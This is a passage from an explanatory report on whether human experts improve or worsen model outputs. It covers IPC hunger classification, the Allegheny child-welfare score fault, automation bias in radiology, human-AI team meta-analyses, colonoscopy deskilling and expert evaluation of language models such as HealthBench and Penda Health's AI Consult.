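Harbach and colleagues give no example of a forecast before and after an expert's correction, and they report no accuracy figures. The team of nine, four of whom work for UNHCR, cites the method's use in two policy briefs, a chapter in an OECD report and a briefing for ambassadors in Kyiv as evidence that it works. An earlier forecasting tool that included the team's previous model had no users after its project ended, so adoption is an achievement. But officials may well trust a model more because their colleagues helped to set its weights, whether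 or not its forecasts are good.

### How analysts agree on a phase of hunger

Hunger is harder to measure than displacement, because displaced people can be counted. The main international system for judging hunger, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), depends on expert agreement. It has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. People in phase 3 (crisis) or worse need urgent help, and aid organisations use the results to decide where to send it.

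Analysts from government, UN agencies and aid groups meet to determine the phase from several kinds of evidence rather than a single measurement. They consider what households are eating, whether they are skipping meals or selling livestock, and how many children are malnourished. They compare this with the likely causes, such as poor rain, high prices or fighting, and agree on the share of people in each phase. They then assign the area the most severe phase for which at least 20 per cent of its people are in that phase or a worse one.

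For example, suppose analysts judge that 4,000 of a district's 100,000 people are in emergency and 17,000 in crisis. Together they make up 21 per cent, so the district is in phase 3. If the analysts had put 15,000 in crisis, the total would have been 19 per cent and the district would be in phase 2. A difference of 2,000 people, which is too small for any survey to measure reliably, can determine whether the map shows a district as in crisis.

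In *Developing a monitoring process for IPC Acute Food Insecurity analyses*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Roelvink (2024) gives two reasons for seeking consensus. Experts who know the country can link the result to causes that somebody can address, and organisations that took part are more likely to accept it. But reaching agreement takes so much time and data that most countries do it only once or twice a year. In between, they rely on projections for the next 3 to 12 months, based on assumptions about rain, prices and conflict.

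### Turning assumptions into numbers in Malawi

Roelvink set out to build an AI system that would warn the IPC when those assumptions stopped being true. But a computer can't check an assumption such as "maize prices will stay high" unless someone says how high. She therefore first asked IPC experts in Malawi to put numbers on the assumptions behind their latest analysis, using maize prices and monthly rainfall.

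The experts had to set two kinds of threshold. Within the validity thresholds, they were certain that the assumption still held. Outside the invalidity thresholds, they were certain that it had failed badly enough to make the analysis wrong. Suppose analysts expect maize to cost about 700 kwacha a kilo. They might set the validity thresholds at 600 and 800, and the upper invalidity threshold at 1,000. At 750, nobody needs to do anything, and at 1,100, the country needs a new analysis. At 900, the experts don't know whether the analysis still holds, and Roelvink suggests that a model could help them decide.

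The second kind of limit is harder to set because a failed assumption doesn't always change the result. For example, maize may cost more than expected in a district where most families still have their own harvest. It seemed too large a step to judge when one factor would change the overall phase, so the experts judged only when it would change the rating for the aspect of food security it affected most directly.

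Rainfall also affects hunger less directly than prices do. When maize becomes more expensive, poor families can buy less of it. Low rainfall matters only if it comes at the wrong time for the crop, and its effect then depends on household stocks and later prices. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts were on average 0.92 points more confident in their validity thresholds for maize than in those for rain. Only 12 people answered, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

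The exercise also revealed that analysts had originally listed rainfall as a risk for most of the areas but, for some of them, had never written down what rainfall they expected. They had seen projected maize prices but no projected rainfall. A group can agree on a phase without noticing that its members expect different rainfall.

Most participants were neutral or positive about their ability to set thresholds, and they generally found it easy to agree on them as a group, though one found it very difficult. But the evidence is thin. The thesis gives the number of experts as 18, but because of scheduling and technical problems, its list of sessions shows 12 analysts, some of whom worked alone. Participants were also reconstructing assumptions from months earlier, and the survey measured their confidence, which is a poor guide to whether their thresholds were right. Roelvink concludes that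 much work remains to connect the experts' knowledge with the technical side.

### When the consensus undercounts

A 2025 study in Nature Food suggests that the experts' agreed figures are often too low. The researchers examined IPC analyses from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering more than 900 million people. They estimated from the underlying household data that about 293 million people were in phase 3 or worse, compared with about 227 million in the official figures. If their estimate is right, the analysts missed more than one in five of the people who needed urgent help.

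They also looked at the distribution of the official figures and found that an unusual number of areas came out just below 20 per cent, the threshold for phase 3. There is no reason for actual hunger levels to cluster there. The most likely explanation is that analysts who faced conflicting evidence tended to choose the less serious classification.

The recalculated figure is open to dispute because nobody has directly measured who is in phase 3. Household indicators often conflict, and the total depends on how researchers combine them. Local analysts may have good reasons to discount a survey, for instance if it took place just before the harvest. But such reasons should raise some estimates and lower others, so they don't explain a cluster on one side of the threshold.

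Another defence of caution is that money is short. Roelvink notes that donors met only 56 per cent of humanitarian funding needs in 2022, and that overestimating hunger in one place takes aid from another. These are reasons to rank areas correctly, but if analysts make every borderline area look better than it is, aid still goes to the wrong places and donors see a total that is too low. Analysts who want to be cautious could report a range and leave the choice to those who spend the money.

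### Models that learn from the consensus

Many machine-learning forecasts of hunger use IPC phases as their labels, so analysts' mistakes become errors in the labels, as radiologists' mistakes do for X-ray models. If analysts have wrongly kept a district out of phase 3, a model that correctly places it there appears to have raised a false alarm.

The labels also include the effects of aid. IPC analysts classify current conditions, including the effect of any food aid, and mark areas that would probably be worse without it. A model trained on the phases without data on aid deliveries may learn that a badly affected district is fairly safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. If an agency then moved its food elsewhere because of the forecast, that decision would make the forecast wrong. A food-security analyst would know to ask for the delivery records.

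Developers can avoid some of this by predicting what households report, such as how often they went without a meal, and leaving analysts to assign the IPC phase. Such a model can still be wrong, but a later survey can reveal the error. It could also be useful in the long gaps between IPC analyses. Steinberg (2026) reports in *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* that the World Food Programme already uses AI tools in Somalia, in a system called HungerMap Live, to analyse its partners' data and place supplies before conditions get worse. The agency can't reach all 6 million Somalis facing hunger, so an error in ranking areas directly affects who gets food.

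These models still need people to collect and interpret new data. In January 2025 the United States froze foreign aid, and the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which it had funded since the 1980s, stopped work and took its website offline. FEWS NET's analysts use the IPC's scale but don't need a national government to agree with their conclusions. Countries could still carry out IPC analyses, but aid agencies lost regular projections and an independent opinion to compare with the IPC consensus. The network went back online later that year. A forecasting model could have kept producing forecasts during the interruption, but for countries where FEWS NET supplied its labels, there would have been no new labels to check them against.

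## Do experts catch a model's mistakes in use, or add their own?

When the peace committees in Akobo hold back a response to the forecast, they may prevent a false alarm or delay help that people need. Anyone who can overrule a model can correct its errors or add new ones, so how useful the check is depends on how often each happens.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a model errs on a share e of cases. An expert reviews every output, catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct outputs. Review lowers the number of errors only if

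c × e > w × (1 − e)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the expert removes an error, and the right side is the share in which the expert adds one. If the model gets 5 per cent of cases wrong (e), it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the expert also overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct answers (w), that adds 47.5 errors on average, so the expert must catch more than 95 per cent of the model's 50 errors to reduce the total.

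With w fixed at 5 per cent, the requirement depends heavily on how good the model is.

| Model's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the expert adds | Share of the model's errors the expert must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | more than 20% |
| 100 | 45 | more than 45% |
| 50 | 47.5 | more than 95% |
| 20 | 49 | impossible, even at 100% |

An expert who improves a weak model's results can therefore make a strong model's results worse. If a hospital switches to a better model, its reviewers may start to do harm without changing how they work.

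A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still help, but only by choosing well when to step in. A reviewer who ignores the model and always enters their own answer to a yes-or-no question has to be more accurate than the model. If that reviewer is right in the same share a of cases whether or not the model is right, then c equals a and w equals 1 − a, and the condition reduces to a > 1 − e.

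The condition also gives every error equal weight. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless recall, a reviewer who catches one cancer but adds nine needless recalls reduces the total harm, even though the number of errors rises by eight. When errors differ in harm, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the harm that each of its errors does.

### Call workers with faulty risk scores

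A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experts notice a model's errors in real work. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of past welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

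Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. It covered 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

This is a natural experiment because the fault, not the researchers or workers, determined which reports got a wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have assigned false scores to real reports of child abuse. If the workers had relied only on the score they saw, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right.

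Workers didn't simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated reports. When a report should have been marked mandatory, workers were about as likely to investigate it whatever score the screen displayed, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

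The workers also took the tool into account. Before they had it, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent.

They were less successful with scores that were too high. They did not investigate 43 per cent of the reports wrongly marked mandatory, but they also did not investigate 34 per cent of all reports marked mandatory. If reviewers reject 43 per cent of false flags and 30 per cent of correct ones, review reduces errors only when more than two in five flags are false.

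That calculation wrongly treats the recalculated score as the right decision. Workers also consider what the caller says and any recent investigation of the family, so some of the sound flags they rejected may not have needed an investigation. The study shows that the workers could often tell a faulty score from a sound one, but not that their overrides protected more children than they endangered.

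The fault did not affect families entirely at random, because wrongly reading a record as zero changes the score only if the family has a record. The families whose scores were too low therefore probably had longer histories, which the workers could look up. The recalculation also used some details that can change as a case develops, such as which adult is the suspected perpetrator. An investigation might therefore have affected the score that De-Arteaga and colleagues later treated as correct, although they expect this to matter less than the database fault.

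De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they still had the original records and the call itself, and because they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The workers also seem to have corrected the scores one at a time without recognising the fault behind them. The researchers think that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust those inputs and stop checking the records.

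### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Radiologists did much worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. It tested for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or the evidence should lead them to reject it. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

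The last column below shows the share of suggestions that would have to be wrong before the radiologists' ratings contained fewer errors than the suggestions did. It comes from applying the condition for useful review to the published accuracy figures.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors needed before review helps |
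|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

When 30 per cent of the system's suggestions were wrong, as in the main test, only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on it, by about one mammogram in 80. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, they would more than double its errors.

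Radiologists would probably behave differently with a more reliable system, because people who work with one learn to trust it. They would overturn fewer correct suggestions, but might also catch fewer wrong ones. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, that the system was simulated, that it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experienced radiologists, but poor evidence of how often this happens at work.

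Experience gave more protection in a brain-scan study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readings, these figures give only a rough estimate of the difference between the groups.

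An AI system can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Hospitals would find such errors hard to notice, because nobody records a disagreement when the reader and the system both miss the same cancer.

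People may be no more gullible about machines than about other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Why accurate advice did not help

A doctor and an AI working together can disappoint even when the AI's suggestions aren't wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received.

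The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their assessments on average, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0 per cent. The predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their probability estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's. Their assessments improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but got worse when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out.

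Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, and treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray as their own reading.

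Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. Based on the same shadow, the AI gives a prediction that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. Multiplying the odds by four would raise the probability to 57 per cent, but it would count the shadow twice. If the prediction justifies multiplying the odds by only 1.2 once the shadow has been counted, the probability should be 29 per cent. A radiologist who double-counts the shadow but gives the AI half weight multiplies the odds by two, the square root of four, and arrives at 40 per cent.

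A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so this error can't by itself make a decision worse. Counting the same evidence twice can do harm, because the radiologist may overshoot the right answer. Given these two errors, the best arrangement in the study left most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction would have been much more worthwhile if they had combined the evidence correctly.

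The correct answers came from the averaged opinions of five chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts. The AI was an academic model from 2019. A newer one might be right more often, but that wouldn't correct how radiologists use it.

Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment on AI recommendations in which participants also held on to their first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

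The same person can reject good advice on one scan and accept bad advice on the next, so these results need not contradict the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed advice too readily. When someone makes both errors, c and w are both worse than they could be. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would lower w but also lower c, so they need a way to tell which advice is wrong.

### The older case for formulas

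Doubts about expert judgment are older than these systems. Meehl made the case for formulas in 1954, and a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues supported it in 2000. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) cites both as evidence that combining information with a formula (the "mechanical" method) predicts better than weighing it up in one's head (the "holistic" method).

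A formula's main advantage is consistency. A simple formula might turn an applicant's test result and interview rating into scores and add them together. Two applicants with the same scores then get the same result, whereas a committee might give more weight to the interview one day and to the test another. The weights in a formula can come from past data or be chosen by experts. The evidence for formulas is therefore compatible with letting experts decide what to measure and how much it should count, as they did for the model of return to Ukraine.

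Practitioners often reply that they use both statistical prediction and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl rejected this in 1996 with the example of a dental school applicant. Suppose an equation predicts that he will succeed, while a committee with the same information expects him to fail. The school can't both admit and reject him, so it has to follow one prediction or the other.

It can, however, use the two in sequence, and Neumann and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In clinical synthesis, a person sees the formula's prediction and then makes the final judgment. Neumann and colleagues class this as holistic because a person still combines the information. The hotline workers and radiologists in this section all worked this way. In mechanical synthesis, the person judges first, and a formula adds that judgment to the other information with a fixed weight. Alur and colleagues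 used mechanical synthesis for X-rays, adjusting a prediction by a fitted amount according to the expert's opinion.

Few practitioners rely on a formula alone to combine information about candidates. In a 1987 survey of 163 industrial psychologists cited by Neumann and colleagues, 2.5 per cent did so, while 42 per cent looked at a formula's prediction and then decided for themselves. The rest used no formula.

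### When people and AI do better together

A larger body of experiments tests whether clinical synthesis works with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

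They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average performance by the spread of individual results. Combinations of people and models did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The pooled results varied widely with the task and with whether the person or the model was stronger.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
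|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

One team's experiments illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI are more accurate alone. The team's AI system was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55 per cent accurate on the reviews and 69 per cent accurate with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 birds. On the reviews, they must have changed at least four of the AI's correct answers in every 100 to wrong ones, and corrected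 too few of its errors to make up for it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the pooled experiments were not designed to test it. Showing people explanations of the AI's output, or statements of its confidence, made no clear difference to whether the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

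The comparison is slightly biased against combinations. When people and AI are about equally good, choosing whichever scored higher in a small experiment partly selects for luck, which inflates the baseline. This bias can't explain a loss as large as 0.54 where the AI was stronger, and it makes the gains where people were stronger more impressive.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

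Many encouraging results, including those of the MASAI breast-screening trial, come from comparing people who use AI with people who don't. This is the right comparison for a clinic where law or ethics requires a doctor to decide, but it doesn't show that a doctor using AI does better than the AI alone.

### Why side information is not enough

Experts may still know things that a model doesn't. That knowledge helps them catch the errors it bears on, but gives them no reason to overrule the model elsewhere. The hotline workers had information from the call and could see records that the faulty score had missed. Jones's committee, by contrast, had the same facts as the equation, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment were looking at the same image the AI had supposedly read.

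In a made-up example, a model assesses 1,000 bleeding patients, 100 of whom take blood thinners that are missing from its data. It is wrong about 40 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900, for 130 errors in all. A physician who reconsiders only the patients on blood thinners corrects 30 of the 40 errors and overturns 10 of the 60 correct answers, which leaves 110 errors. The physician then overrides the model on a hunch for 100 of the other patients. These hunches are no better than chance at finding errors, so about 10 of the overrides correct an error and 90 create one, which raises the total to 190.

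A comparison of total errors would hide the value of the physician's knowledge about blood thinners. The emergency physicians in the bleeding study also noticed things the score couldn't capture, but they were less accurate overall. Similarly, managers who overrode job tests had met the applicants, but the people they hired left sooner. Agarwal and colleagues observed both effects in a single experiment. The clinical history made radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not, because the radiologists combined them badly with what they already knew.

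### Skill after routine use of AI

Using a model may also change an expert's ability to catch errors. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

AI clearly helps doctors find adenomas while they are using it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 20 per cent. Doctors using AI also removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. Doctors are supposed to screen out such false alarms, but they evidently acted on many of them.

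Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

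They may have come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things had changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the fall.

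It is also unclear how much the fall would matter to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but they are too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

A Norwegian trial with a better design found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

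| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they showed almost no lasting gain once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Their later rate of 36.3 per cent overstates the gain because the three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did only 56 of the 476 later colonoscopies. The experienced doctors showed no measurable change.

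The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A moderate decline would be consistent with both intervals. The Norwegian trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Doctors may also look harder when they know the AI is gone for good than when they still use it on some days.

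*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", in which a trainee who relies on AI never acquires the skill, and "mis-skilling", in which the trainee learns something false from the AI. Neither colonoscopy study can test for these two problems. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The Allegheny workers who noticed faulty scores had also learned their job without using scores.

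## Do experts still correct today's language models?

The Allegheny hotline workers had one score to check, and researchers could later recalculate what it should have been. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, writes free text, and two very different answers to the same question can both be good, so there is often no single label to compare an answer with. Experts instead write down what a good answer should contain, grade the model's answers, or edit its drafts.

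The models that experts now correct already contain a great deal of knowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, note that leading models often outperform physicians on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They add that these gains had not yet measurably benefited patients in real clinics.

### How physicians write marking criteria

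OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that a reply should meet or avoid and gave each one points. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

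Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has swallowed a button battery. The criteria below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to an emergency department at once | +10 | yes | no |
| Explains that a stuck battery can burn the gullet | +4 | yes | yes |
| Asks when the child swallowed it | +4 | no | yes |
| Suggests making the child vomit | −8 | yes | no |

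Reply A earns 6 of 18 points, or 33 per cent. Reply B earns 8, or 44 per cent, even though it lacks the advice to take the child to hospital. If the physicians had given the criterion for that advice 20 points, A would have scored 57 per cent and B 29. Setting the points is therefore a medical judgment, much like setting the threshold for surgery in the ovarian cancer model.

Criteria can also record more of an expert's know-how than a label can. For example, the criterion "Asks when the child swallowed it" describes a step a good doctor takes that no diagnosis code would contain.

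OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 32 per cent on HealthBench, and its o3, from April 2025, scored 60 per cent. OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, in some cases starting from a model's reply. By HealthBench's scoring, the physicians improved on replies from models of September 2024 but not on those from models of April 2025. However, the scoring rewards replies that cover many points, which favours models that write at length and may penalise doctors who write short, good replies.

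Bad replies are also easy to miss in an average score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. The findings cover models from early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken.

OpenAI later took a similar approach outside medicine with GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the professionals who designed the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience in their field.

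### Writing criteria for an AI grader

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes how a small team at an American university involved experts, the university's teaching consultants, in building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A researcher worked alongside the developers for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025.

The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up the idea because recording might have changed the conversations and discouraged lecturers from coming. Instead, they built a simulated lecturer that asked questions in a chat window, and 18 experts typed replies at their own pace. This produced more than 130 conversations, but the questions became repetitive, and one expert could get through only two or three at a time.

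There were too few real replies to train a model, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial conversations based on them. As a result, most of the chatbot's training data wasn't written by experts. The developers checked the trained chatbot but didn't check the artificial conversations directly.

Experts had more influence over the marking criteria. The developers had drafted a generic set from online advice, and in three workshops, pairs of experts revised it for an AI grader to apply. Some kept losing track of whether they were supposed to judge the chatbot or the criteria. The experts could see where the AI grader's scores differed from their own, but they couldn't test how new wording would change the scores, so they made mostly minor edits. One expert asked for a way to test changes live.

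The arrangement stopped working when the team asked experts to grade the chatbot's replies. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This was too tedious, so the developers took over the grading, reasoning that after the workshops they knew roughly how an expert would judge. They also used the AI grader, although its scores could change when they edited the prompt (the instructions it received).

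The developers paid less attention to criteria on which both models they were comparing scored perfectly. This makes sense when choosing between two models, but is risky when checking a single model. A criterion such as "does not reveal another lecturer's problems" should stay in the test even if every model passes, because the next version might fail.

Several experts also wondered what would happen to their knowledge. One described giving "all my tips and tricks" to a simulator that was, in effect, trying to take the expert's job. They were willing to help largely because the university ran the project, and would have been less comfortable helping a company. The study followed one team and didn't measure whether the chatbot got worse as the experts did less.

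### How often AI graders agree with experts

Szymanski, who led that study, had earlier compared AI graders with dietitians and mental health specialists in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). The AI and the experts each chose the better answer from the same pairs. They agreed 68 per cent of the time in dietetics and 64 per cent in mental health, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

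On more specific questions, including whether an answer was accurate, the order reversed, and the AI grader generally agreed less with the dietitians than with the mental health specialists. Telling it to judge as an expert in the field helped in some cases but sharply lowered its agreement with the mental health specialists about clarity. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI grader that works in one profession will work in another.

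*Key Considerations* adds that AI graders inherit the biases of the models they are built on and can miss subtle errors. A team needs an expert most for these errors, since developers can catch the obvious ones themselves.

### A model that checks the clinician

In early trials, doctors consulted a language model and then made their own decisions. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had no patient to examine, only the same text as the model, and those who could use GPT-4 made little use of it even though it outscored them.

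Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the roles. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult checks their work as follows:

1. The officer fills in part of the patient's record, such as the history, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to the next field.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems.
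3. The officer sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers may ignore the bell but have to acknowledge the pop-up.
4. The officer changes the plan or leaves it as it is.

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, comparing officers who had the tool with officers who didn't. Penda had in effect assigned officers to the two groups at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the records. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult in the main study period, according to each grader.

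| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The physicians' figures imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57 to 49 per cent of visits, which is a worthwhile improvement but still leaves many errors.

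The alerts did little by themselves. In the first month, officers with the tool left serious warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, almost as often as officers without it left problems that would have triggered such warnings. After Penda made the tool faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it and showed officers how they compared with their peers, the share fell to 20 per cent. Officers with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed level among officers without the tool.

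### What agreement between graders can hide

The two AI graders mostly found larger benefits than the physicians did, so it matters which of them to believe. The physicians were not a firm standard. When two of them graded the same visit on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other 66 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the category. Their agreement on whether there had been an error at all was only modestly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

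GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other. On history-taking, its scores were within a point of a physician's 87 per cent of the time, while two physicians' scores were within a point of each other 78 per cent of the time.

Higher agreement between graders points to higher accuracy if their mistakes are unrelated, but these mistakes may be related because the physicians and models all read the same written record. Every grader may rate a thorough, well-organised note highly, whether or not the patient got better care. The AI graders may also have favoured notes that an officer had revised on the advice of another OpenAI model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

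### Physicians who had seen the patients

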